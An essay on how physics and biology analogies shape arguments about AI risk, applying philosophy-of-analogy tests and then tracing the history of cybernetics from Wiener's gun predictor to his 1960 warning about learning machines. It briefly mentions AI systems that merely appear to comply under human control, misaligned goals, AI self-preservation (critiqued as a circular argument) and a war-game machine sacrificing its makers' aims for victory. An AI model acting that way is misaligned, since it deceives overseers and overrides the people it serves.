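# How physics and biology metaphors shape arguments about AI risk and design

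## Metaphors, analogies and models, and how to test an argument from likeness

Writers often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with physical and biological systems. Some researchers compare training an AI system with human evolution, and infer that a trained system may develop goals its makers never intended. Others compare progress in AI with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each event sets off more events of the same kind, and infer that progress could become very fast once it passes some threshold. Still others treat AI as a new species. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes this last approach. It studies human control over AI from an evolutionary perspective, and sets out when mutual dependence could keep humans and AI together and when natural selection could break down their relationship.

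People use comparisons with physics and biology to predict how AI systems will behave, and they rely on those predictions when they argue over research, company policy and law. Philosophers of science have long studied when a likeness supports a conclusion. Most of their examples come from astronomy, electricity and chemistry, but their methods apply to AI with little change.

The AI arguments often refer to gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers choose a formula that measures the network's error on examples. The training program works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce that error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the process many times. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where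 *L* is the measured error, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

In natural selection, a population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. This requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, but nobody has to choose a goal or measure an error.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system may still be very competent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it describes an alignment safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has no misaligned goals that might lead to egregious harm. A system's behaviour can be a poor guide to its aims. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, human control can favour systems that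 merely appear to comply, even where no system sets out to deceive.

### Metaphor, analogy and model

A metaphor describes one thing in the vocabulary of another without stating which parts correspond. In *Analogy*, the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner (2025) gives the example of time as a commodity, which people spend, save and waste. An analogy specifies the correspondences. It pairs the parts and relations of a familiar system, the source, with those of a less familiar one, the target. The list of pairs is the mapping. An argument from analogy adds an inference. If the source and target are alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature too, though this never follows with certainty.

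Many scientific models began as analogies. People judge an analogy by the similarity between its source and target, but they judge a model by how well it accounts for the available data about the phenomenon. The philosopher Paul Bartha makes this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), following Daniela Bailer-Jones (2002). An economist may borrow a growth equation from the study of bacteria, but once the economist fits it to sales figures, the similarity between sales and bacteria no longer matters. Similarity still matters for model organisms such as fruit flies and mice, because biologists need results to carry over from one species to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* classes these organisms as surrogate models, which biologists study in place of humans.

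An analogy can be material or formal. In what the philosopher Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s still frames the subject, called a material analogy, two things share features that people can notice without a theory of either. Echoes resemble reflections, for example, and loudness resembles brightness, and people saw these likenesses long before they had theories of sound or light. In a formal analogy, two systems obey the same mathematics. Ohm's law for a wire, Δ*v* = *iR*, makes the voltage difference equal to the current times a constant, and Poiseuille's law for a fluid in a pipe makes the pressure difference equal to the rate of flow times a constant. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found cybernetics, sorted models along similar lines in the 1940s. Hesse thought a purely formal analogy useless for prediction. Later philosophers have disputed this with cases from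 twentieth-century physics, in which physicists carried methods between the theory of heat and quantum field theory although the two subjects differ greatly in physical content.

### Suggesting, supporting, steering

Scientists use analogies to suggest hypotheses, support them, and guide research programmes. Joseph Priestley's work on electricity is a clear example of the first use. Priestley knew that gravity exerts no net force inside a uniform shell. In 1769 he took the absence of electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere as a sign that electrical force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance.

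*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) is a recent example from AI. It starts from what it calls a biological analogy, that evolution keeps critical genes fixed while other genes vary. It then proposes penalizing drift in certain probability distributions to keep a "safety circuit" fixed while the rest of an AI model's network changes through repeated self-improvement. In experiments on several models, this implicit anchoring did substantially better than explicit safety supervision. The biology is loose, because critical genes do mutate. They stay stable over generations because organisms with broken copies tend to die or leave fewer offspring. This doesn't weaken the result, which rests on the experiments.

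An analogy has to meet a higher standard when it is used to support a claim, because the likeness must then count as a reason for belief. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also kill pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) uses an analogy as support when he argues that expectations about the safety of artificial general intelligence should draw much more on the one existing instance of general intelligence, the kind found in animals and especially in humans.

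An analogy can also guide a whole field's research. Hot gases give off light only at certain frequencies, seen as separate lines in a spectrum. Before anyone had a theory of the atom, George Stokes, George Stoney and other nineteenth-century physicists compared these lines with the notes of a tuning fork or a vibrating string. Strings sound at frequencies in whole-number ratios, so the physicists searched the spectra for such ratios. The search was reasonable, but it failed, and quantum theory later explained atomic spectra in an entirely different way. Physicists noticed the failure because they could measure the spectra. Bartha describes a worse possibility, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched and, in the words of Nancy Stepan, leads researchers to "construct… data that conform to it".

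### Hesse's table

The standard vocabulary for analysing an analogy goes back to a 1921 treatise on probability by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Hesse developed it with the example of a gas, which physicists pictured as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. The positive analogy is the features that the source (the balls) and the target (the gas molecules) are known to share, such as mass. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as colour, which balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Both new hypotheses and the conclusions of arguments from analogy come from the neutral analogy.

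Hesse wrote the source and the target in parallel columns. Relations across the table are similarities and differences. Relations down each column connect the features of one system with one another, usually as causes and effects. Two famous arguments look like this:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Reid, 1785: known similarities | The Earth orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon and obeys gravity | Mars orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has moons and obeys gravity |
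| Inferred similarity | The Earth supports life | Mars may support life |
| Benjamin Franklin, 1749: known similarities | The "electrical fluid" of the laboratory gives light, moves swiftly and crookedly, cracks, passes through metals, melts them, kills animals and starts fires (twelve features in all) | Lightning does the same |
| Inferred similarity | Pointed metal attracts the fluid | Pointed metal may attract lightning |

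Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable features. The source's features must be causally connected to the feature in question (the causal condition). And nothing essential to that connection may belong to the negative analogy, the known differences between source and target. The comparison of heat with a fluid failed the third requirement. It had guided the theory of heat conduction well, but a fluid keeps its quantity as it flows, and nineteenth-century experiments showed that heat does not.

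Reid's argument does poorly on the causal condition. Turning on an axis and obeying gravity may matter to life in some remote way, but they do not produce it. The Moon does both, and nothing lives there. Hesse discussed a similar argument, the inference from humans on the Earth to humans on the Moon, in a passage that John Norton quotes in full in *Analogy* (2011). Hesse judged the argument stronger for Venus, because Venus is more like the Earth, but added that it fails if the target has features that tend to prevent human life. Venus is close to the Earth in size, but it has such a feature, a surface hot enough to melt lead.

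Franklin's argument is a harder case for Hesse's causal condition, because Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve shared features and the attraction to points. It was still a good argument, because the twelve shared features are what one would expect if lightning and the electrical fluid were the same thing, in which case lightning should be attracted to points too. Bartha concludes that the causal condition is on the right track but too strict, since a strong correlation can sometimes substitute for a known cause. Franklin also did not rely on the likeness alone, and ended the passage with "Let the experiment be made."

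### Why counting similarities fails

A long list of similarities, like Franklin's, does not necessarily make an argument better. There is no agreed way to count properties, and whoever presents an analogy picks which ones to list, so an advocate will stress the likenesses more than a critic would. The same problem affects John Stuart Mill's rule that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share any further property is nine in ten.

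In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample that no change to the arithmetic can answer. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, which means having the same length. The two relations have the same logical structure. Every item bears the relation to itself; if *a* bears it to *b*, then *b* bears it to *a*; and if *a* bears it to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* bears it to *c*. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock.

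Gentner's theory of structure mapping, the most influential account in psychology, is meant to improve on counting similarities by giving relations more weight than single features. It holds that people prefer mappings that carry over a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, to mappings that match isolated facts. This has good experimental support as a description of how people think, but it can mislead as a test of whether an inference is sound. For example, the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes make life on Mars a little more plausible. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more completely than ancient Mars does, because ancient Mars was warmer, but ancient Mars was more likely to have life because cold works against life. Gentner also reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino on which sources come to mind. People had to argue for a course of action in a situation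 that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent drew on the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not.

Adding more instances of the source does not always help. Keynes, in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, held that a new instance is valuable only because it may lack some feature the earlier ones shared, and so show that the conclusion does not depend on that feature. Minai appeals to animals and humans, whose minds vary enormously but all evolved and all control living bodies. Studying more species would therefore not show whether a general intelligence without those two features would behave the same way.

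### Local facts or general guidelines

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, concludes from the failure of such rules that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. He argues that each good inference depends on a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, and that scientists have to establish this fact by investigation.

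Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon in 1610 illustrates this. Through a telescope, he saw points of light in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit region, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do. Norton argues that the inference from the Earth to the Moon rests on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. From that fact, Galileo could use simple geometry to infer that there were mountains and to estimate their height, which he put at up to four miles. The comparison didn't have to be with the Earth, since a face turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first, would have served as well.

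Norton's other main case concerns gases and liquids in pipes. A moving fluid loses momentum to the walls through friction, and a hot one also loses heat to them. Engineers use the Reynolds analogy between the two processes because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard. In its exact form, the analogy says that a number for friction, divided by eight, equals a number for heat transfer. Engineers test it by measuring both sides. It holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for all fluids in smooth flow. They could not have found these limits just by inspecting the similarities between the two processes.

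Norton also warns against trusting the causal condition too far. Galileo thought certain lunar depressions resembled seas, and later astronomers saw canals on Mars. Water would have a causal connection with seas and canals, but the arguments failed because there was no water.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal rule exists but thinks Norton has described only the easy cases, such as that of Galileo, who already understood shadows. Early in an inquiry, the fact that covers both systems is often what the researcher hopes to find. The physicists who compared spectra with tuning forks had no separate evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so on Norton's account they had no warrant. Bartha thinks their idea was worth considering until the measurements went against it.

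In Bartha's alternative, the researcher first states the connection in the source, whether causal, statistical or mathematical, and lists the factors it depends on. The argument passes if at least one of those factors is known to have a counterpart in the target and none is known to lack one. For example, among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *c* − *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), and calculus puts the maximum at *x* = *c*/2. The analogous conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a fixed total length of edges. The proof for rectangles uses a formula for perimeter, a formula for area and a theorem about maxima. All three have counterparts for boxes, so the conjecture is a good one even without a general theorem that covers both shapes.

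Bartha's view is the better account of how inquiry begins, but an argument that passes his test shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating, not how probable it is. Bartha explains this with Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The known similarities between two systems are usually already part of the background knowledge *K*. If the analogy *E* adds nothing to *K*, then Pr(*H* | *E* and *K*) equals Pr(*H* | *K*), and the hypothesis *H* is no more probable than before. An analogy can help to set a starting probability for a new hypothesis, but changing that probability afterward takes new evidence. An AI policy that depends on a risk being likely therefore needs more than the finding that the risk deserves study.

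### Five questions

From this literature one can draw five questions to put to any argument that moves from physics or biology to AI.

1. *What maps to what?* The advocate should be able to fill in Hesse's two columns, including the rows where the systems differ. A metaphor that nobody can turn into a table has no definite conclusion to assess.
2. *What causes the feature in the source?* This is Hesse's causal condition, with Bartha's allowance for strong correlations. Achinstein's swans fail here, because the matched structure does not explain why swans flock.
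3. *Is that cause present in the target?* If it is known to be absent, the argument fails, as it did for the lunar seas. If nobody knows, the argument gives a reason to find out.
4. *Would an equally good source give the opposite answer?* Someone who reasoned from the lifeless Moon instead of the Earth could use much of Reid's list to argue that Mars is dead. The question matters all the more because people tend to recall sources that look like the target, whether or not the same causes operate in them.
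5. *Can the claim now be tested on the target directly?* Franklin could fly a kite or raise a rod, while Reid could not visit Mars. Where a test is possible, its result should replace the analogy. Researchers can train and examine today's AI systems at will, though claims about systems that nobody has yet built will remain partly out of reach.

These questions also help expose arguments that assume their conclusions. An argument from analogy does this when someone who doubted the conclusion would have no reason to accept the mapping. Suppose someone argues that AI is a new species, that species struggle to survive, and that AI will therefore struggle to survive. If the only reason to call AI a species is that it will try to preserve itself, the first premise assumes the conclusion. The tuning-fork argument would have had the same flaw if a physicist had treated "atoms vibrate like tuning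 forks" as established and derived whole-number ratios from it, because only the analogy supported that premise.

The fault is easy to miss because a comparison lets the speaker leave the general claim unstated. Aristotle recommended likenesses to debaters for this reason, because an opponent accepts a particular case more readily when the general principle behind it is harder to see. The remedy is to restate the comparison in words that a doubter would accept. For instance, "AI systems reproduce" becomes "people and programs copy files of weights from one machine to another". The restatement is true, and it leaves open whether anything in the copied system works to bring about the copying.

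## Cybernetics compares animals with machines, 1943 to 1960

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of American weapons research during the Second World War. Its founders compared nerves with circuits, brains with computers, and living cells with machines that build machines. They stated most of these comparisons precisely enough for other scientists to check them.

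### Aiming a gun

Early in the war, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on how to shoot down fast aircraft at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) explains that a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the right height, and the plane could travel two miles in that time. Gunners therefore had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a predictor, a machine to calculate this position from the plane's recent path.

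A motor then turns the gun to the direction that the predictor gives. If the gun points 10 degrees too far to the left, a sensor measures the gap, the motor turns the gun to the right by an amount that depends on the gap, and the sensor measures again. This is feedback, control that uses a system's error relative to a goal as input. Engineers call this kind negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to a signal, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl.

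Whether the gun settles on its target depends on the strength of the correction. If the error is *e* and the motor turns the gun by *k* times *e* at each step, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If *k* is 1.5, the gun swings past the target to −5 and back to 2.5, but it still settles. If *k* is 2.5, the errors run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, and the swings keep growing. The errors die away only when *k* is between 0 and 2. Delay makes the swinging worse because the motor corrects an error that is already out of date. Engineers call the wild swinging "hunting" and prevent it with damping, which takes energy out of the swings.

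Feedback is useful because it corrects errors whatever their cause. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gives the example of a ship's steering engine. When friction slows the tiller, the remaining error in its position lets in more steam and the engine pushes harder, so the ship responds to the wheel about the same way under light and heavy loads.

### A question for a physiologist

Wiener and Bigelow came to think that people control their movements by feedback. Someone who decides to pick up a pencil doesn't choose which muscles to contract or even know which ones they are. Wiener argued that the hand can reach the pencil only if the nervous system continually receives information about the remaining distance.

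If people control their movements by feedback, those movements should break down in the ways that feedback machines do. Doctors already knew of one example, tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that attacks the nervous system. Patients lose the sense of where their limbs are, like a gun whose sensor has failed, and cannot pick up a pencil unless sight or something else makes up for the loss. To find out whether people also suffered from the opposite fault, too much correction, Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness made patients overshoot when they reached for something and go into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often found it in people with injuries to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

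Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, published the comparison. Laid out in Hesse's columns, it looks like this:

| | Source: a machine that chases a light | Target: a patient with cerebellar disease |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hit a moving light | Carry a glass of water to the mouth |
| Report of the error | Direction and strength of the light | Sight and the sense of limb position |
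| What happens | Larger and larger swings, and the machine misses | Larger and larger swings, and the water spills |
| Cause | Too little damping | Inferred: poor control of feedback in the nervous system |
| Known differences | Metal parts, electric currents | Proteins, nerve cells |

The analogy specifies a cause, as Hesse's causal condition requires. In any system that works by correcting its errors, corrections that are too strong or too late produce growing swings, and the arithmetic is the same for motors and muscles. The differences in the bottom row don't weaken the analogy, because none of them affects that cause. The comparison also led to a prediction that could have failed, since Rosenblueth might have replied that no such illness existed. It also implies that a fault in feedback should appear only while the patient is trying to do something, and these patients show no obvious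 disturbance at rest. A loose likeness between shaking people and shaking machines would not have distinguished them from patients with Parkinson's disease, whose tremor is usually worst at rest.

Wiener called Rosenblueth's answer "a most significant confirmation", and it did support the idea that some voluntary movement depends on feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues also suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback, but the tremor is only a clue to that. The historian Ehud Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, describes the machine as a how-possibly account, which shows one way the behaviour could come about. Physiologists had to study the brain to learn whether it works that way. They have since confirmed that the cerebellum coordinates movement, but many now think it works largely by prediction, because signals from the limbs arrive too late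 to guide fast actions.

### Purpose as feedback

The 1943 paper was mostly about defining purpose in a way that would fit both animals and machines. It proposed looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving aside its inner workings. It called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense. A roulette wheel does not, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition.

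Teleology had long meant explanation by ends, and scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues then redefined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A torpedo steers by its current error, so no future event has to act on the present. The three also held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, though not always during the act. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for visual feedback to alter the movement.

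In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions are too broad. The 1943 paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object behaves whenever things move around it. Taylor also imagined a torpedo that a ship tows on a rope. The rope pulls the torpedo back whenever it strays, and it may eventually hit the ship, yet nobody would say it has a purpose. Another of Taylor's cases shows that the definition is also too narrow. Someone who gropes in the dark for matches is acting with a purpose even if there are no matches there, and so no object to reach or to give off a signal.

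Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper, and they dismissed several of his objections as quarrels over words. Their best argument was an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is steering.

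The towed torpedo is the weaker of Taylor's cases. The ship supplies the energy, so the torpedo's motion is passive under the 1943 scheme, which applies purpose only to active behavior. The missing matches are a stronger objection. Explaining the search requires supposing that the person has some idea of matches to compare with what the hand finds, and the 1943 paper had left aside ideas along with other inner workings. The car shows the same limit. During the chase, one set of equations may describe both drivers, but a human driver might brake on seeing that it was the wrong man. An observer who has watched only the chase cannot tell which driver would do that.

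### The enemy pilot

The historian Peter Galison, in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), traces the feedback picture of behaviour to Wiener's wartime work. To forecast a plane's path, Wiener had to treat the pilot and plane as a single device that behaved in regular ways. Galison argues that this enemy pilot became the model for the Allied gunner, then for people in general, and eventually for much of nature. Wiener's own account lends this some support. He wrote that the gunners were part of the fire-control system, so the engineers also needed a mathematical description of them.

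Feedback had passed its test in the clinic, but its wartime origin still bears on how far the analogy extends. Wiener explained that a pilot is predictable because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and under the strain of combat he will probably fall back on his training. Wiener added that gunners would have little hope of hitting a pilot who could use his chances as a good poker player does. The analogy was therefore based on a man with unusually little freedom. Most people have more choices most of the time, and the gunnery work did not show that the same description would fit them.

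The predictor was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. In his view, cybernetics began by generalising feedback as far as it would go. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Cybernetics* (1996), an online notebook page, doubts that it went very far. He grants that control in animals resembles control in machines in general ideas such as feedback, but thinks the two differ a good deal in their details, and adds that animals also have control without feedback. In 2021 he called this verdict a little harsh, saying he had been too optimistic in assuming that everyone who needed the general ideas had already absorbed them.

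### A model of a cat

In 1945 Rosenblueth and Wiener examined the method behind such comparisons in *The Role of Models in Science*. Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, counts this paper among the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to understand without abstraction, which they defined as replacing the thing under study with "a model of similar but simpler structure" (quoted in Podnieks, *Philosophy of Modeling*, 2018).

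They divided models into material and formal ones, much as Hesse later divided analogies. A material model, such as the machine that chases a light, is a physical system that represents a more complicated one. A formal model describes only the structure of the original, in statements or equations. The rule that each error is (1 − *k*) times the last is a formal model, and it describes the gun and the patient's hand equally well, though perhaps only roughly.

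The paper is best known for the remark, recorded by Today in Science History, that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". Nobody can draw a false conclusion about a cat by studying that same cat, but doing so makes the cat no easier to understand. A useful model has to differ from its target. These differences are called the negative analogy, and the scientist must check that they don't affect the relevant cause.

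For example, the 1943 paper compares television with the human eye. A television camera or receiver of the time handled a picture one point at a time, some 20 million points a second, as though it had a single light-sensitive cell. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, which work side by side. This difference matters to a biologist who wants to know how animals see, but an engineer who wants a machine to follow a light can ignore it.

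### The brain as a computer

Also in 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a formal model of the nerve cell. The mathematician John von Neumann described a simple version in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Each unit has inputs that excite it, inputs that inhibit it, and a threshold of 1 or 2. If the number of exciting pulses that arrive together reaches the threshold and no inhibiting pulse arrives, the unit sends out a pulse after a fixed delay.

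These units can do logic. In Malapi-Nelson's example, a bird should eat an object only if it is round and purple. One input carries a pulse when the object is round, and the other when it is purple. A unit with a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs carry a pulse, which gives "and". A threshold of 1 gives "or", and an inhibiting input gives "not". A unit can also send its pulse back to one of its own inputs, so that it keeps firing once it has fired. The network then in effect keeps a record that something happened.

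That last device is what the model has in common with the work on feedback. McCulloch later recalled, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, that the problem in both organisms and machines had become one of "signals in closed paths", where information went round the circuit and energy did not matter. But a closed path is a broader idea than negative feedback, because a unit that keeps itself firing also forms a closed path, yet has no goal and corrects no error.

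McCulloch and Pitts proved, in von Neumann's summary, that some finite network of their kind can carry out any behaviour that people can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This refuted the claim that certain mental functions, even when fully described, are beyond any mechanism, but it didn't show how a brain performs them. McCulloch told the same meeting that none of the theories explains how a nervous system, or a particular computer, carries out a particular operation, since that requires the wiring diagram.

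Von Neumann added that the network whose existence the theorem proves might be far too large to fit in a skull, or even in the physical universe. He also suggested that some abilities may have no short description. For example, people recognise triangles whose sides are curved, broken or indicated only by shading. A full account of how they do this might be longer and harder to follow than a diagram of the visual brain.

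He was equally careful when comparing the brain with an actual computer. In 1948 he estimated that the nervous system had about 10 billion neurons, while a large computer had about 10,000 switching elements. He also described how a nerve signals pressure by sending pulses at a rate that rises with the pressure, perhaps 71 a second for a low pressure and 125 for a high one. If one pulse goes missing, the signal hardly changes, whereas one wrong digit can ruin a number in a computer. Organisms generally keep working despite small faults, while engineers at that time stopped their machines at the first sign of one.

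Von Neumann returned to the subject in 1956 in lectures he was too ill to deliver, published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, shows that von Neumann spent most of this short book on the differences between the two. He granted that the brain is "prima facie" digital, because a neuron either fires or does not. But computers of the time worked one step at a time with high precision, while the brain does many things at once with low precision. He also reasoned that if the brain calculated as a digital computer does, it would need an accuracy of perhaps 12 decimal places. He thought this conclusion worth reaching because it was so implausible, and the natural inference is that the brain does not calculate in that way.

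Some of these differences were specific to 1950s computers and have since narrowed. Today's neural networks descend from McCulloch-Pitts units but have adjustable weights instead of fixed connections. They run on chips that perform many operations at once, often at low precision. Both features of the chips resemble von Neumann's description of the brain, but they don't show that the networks work like brains in other ways.

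### A machine that copies itself

Long before those lectures, von Neumann had decided that the brain was the wrong place to start. On 29 November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that studying it with the methods of neurology was like studying the ENIAC, an early computer that filled a room, with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no finer tool for intervening than a fire hose. According to Lamm, who quotes the letter, he proposed that scientists instead aim for a complete understanding of viruses, including those that infect bacteria, because they are simpler than cells. The most important thing about a virus is that it reproduces, so von Neumann began to ask what a machine would need to copy itself.

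Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods of evolution complexity has increased. Machines seemed unable, in principle, to build others as complex as themselves. A machine that builds another must presumably contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to build from that description, so one would expect each machine to be simpler than the one that built it.

Von Neumann's solution in the 1948 lecture starts with a machine in a reservoir full of floating spare parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has four components.

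1. The constructor, *A*, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. The copier, *B*, duplicates any description without acting on it.
3. The controller, *C*, first makes *A* build the machine described, then makes *B* copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.
4. The description, *I*, is a list of instructions, itself made of parts. Here it describes *A*, *B* and *C* together.

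When this machine runs, *A* reads *I* and builds a new *A*, *B* and *C*. Then *B* copies *I*, and *C* puts the copy inside the new machine, making it identical to the first. The machine uses the description *I* twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. *I* therefore does not have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

The scheme also allows for mutation. The list *I* can describe an extra device *F* as well as *A*, *B* and *C*. A chance change to the description of *F* gives a machine that still reproduces but now builds a different device, and it passes the change on. A change to the description of *A*, *B* or *C* will usually stop reproduction.

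Von Neumann published the lecture in 1951, two years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Biologists then found that cells also use their hereditary material twice. One set of molecules copies the DNA, and another uses it, by way of RNA, to build proteins. The likeness is close, but von Neumann had said that a natural gene probably contains no complete description of what it helps to build, only "general pointers, general cues". As Lamm observes, this warning had little effect, and the metaphor of a genetic program became dominant. Unlike a program in von Neumann's sense, which determines the whole product, a gene has effects that depend on the cell and organism around it.

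Biologists who wanted more than logic from the automaton were dissatisfied. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to von Neumann in 1955 to ask how much information self-reproduction requires. Von Neumann had by then designed a version that runs on a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to fixed rules. He counted only the information in the pattern that copies itself, but Lederberg thought the rules of the grid contained information too, much as a gene relies on the living cell around it. The neurophysiologist John Eccles called the scheme a caricature of reproduction because it assumes a genius who designs the machine and supplies its first instructions.

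Eccles was right that the automaton does not explain how reproduction began, but von Neumann had not claimed that it did. He had shown that a machine can copy itself without contradiction, and had given one design that would do it. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden tiles that lay loose on a track. When shaken, they stayed separate until Penrose added a hooked pair as a seed, after which other tiles hooked together in the same way. The tiles had no constructor and no description, so von Neumann's four components are sufficient for self-copying but not necessary. It took chemical research to discover that cells have something like these components.

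The automaton's design draws mainly on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that one computing machine can imitate any other if it receives a description of that machine. The idea of feedback contributed very little, since the automaton runs through a fixed sequence and never compares the copy with the original.

### The homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took feedback further than Wiener had by building a machine that could change its own feedback when it went wrong. He completed the machine, called the homeostat, in 1948 and described it at length in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent out an electric current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung, and this current pushed on all four magnets. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either returned to the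 centre after a disturbance or drove one another to the ends of their range.

A second loop changed the bad settings. When a magnet swung too far for too long, a switch in that unit moved to another of its 25 positions, giving the unit new connections that Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until the settings held the magnets near the centre. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If an experimenter reversed a wire, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction, the homeostat would switch through new settings until it was stable again.

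Ashby wanted to explain how animals adapt. His example was a kitten that at first behaves foolishly near a fire and later sits at a comfortable distance from it. The kitten's warmth corresponds to the position of a magnet in his machine, the homeostat, the limits it must not pass to the ends of the magnet's range, and changes in its nervous system to the movements of the switch. The first two comparisons are reasonable, but Ashby had much less evidence for the third, because hardly anyone knew what changes in a kitten's brain when it learns.

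Ashby presented the homeostat in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, which brought together mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists from 1946 to 1953. Participants questioned whether a random search for stability counted as learning, and Bigelow doubted that the machine modelled anything in the nervous system. The objections were sound. The homeostat keeps no record of settings that worked, so it has to search from the beginning when an old problem returns, while a kitten remembers how to behave near a fire. The search also becomes impractically long as the machine grows. If each of 100 units had an even chance of finding a good setting on any trial, and all had to succeed on the same trial, the machine would need about 2¹⁰⁰ trials. Ashby recognised this and argued that a large system could adapt only if its parts could settle more or less separately.

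The homeostat shows that a second kind of feedback can repair the first in a machine, but it is much weaker evidence about brains than the tremor. Wiener and Bigelow had reasoned from a particular fault to a particular symptom that a doctor could look for. Recovery after a disturbance, however, is common to so many living and nonliving systems that finding it in both a kitten and a machine is weak evidence of a shared cause.

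### The purpose put into the machine

By 1960 some machines could improve with practice. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers by scoring each possible move on considerations such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Wiener explained in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* that the program learned by adjusting the weight of each consideration so that the total would better predict whether a game was won or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

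Wiener warned about such machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He recalled old stories about magic that grants exactly what people ask for, such as the one about the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and cannot stop it. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. It would pursue victory as the games defined it, even if that meant sacrificing everything its makers wanted to protect. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started should be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

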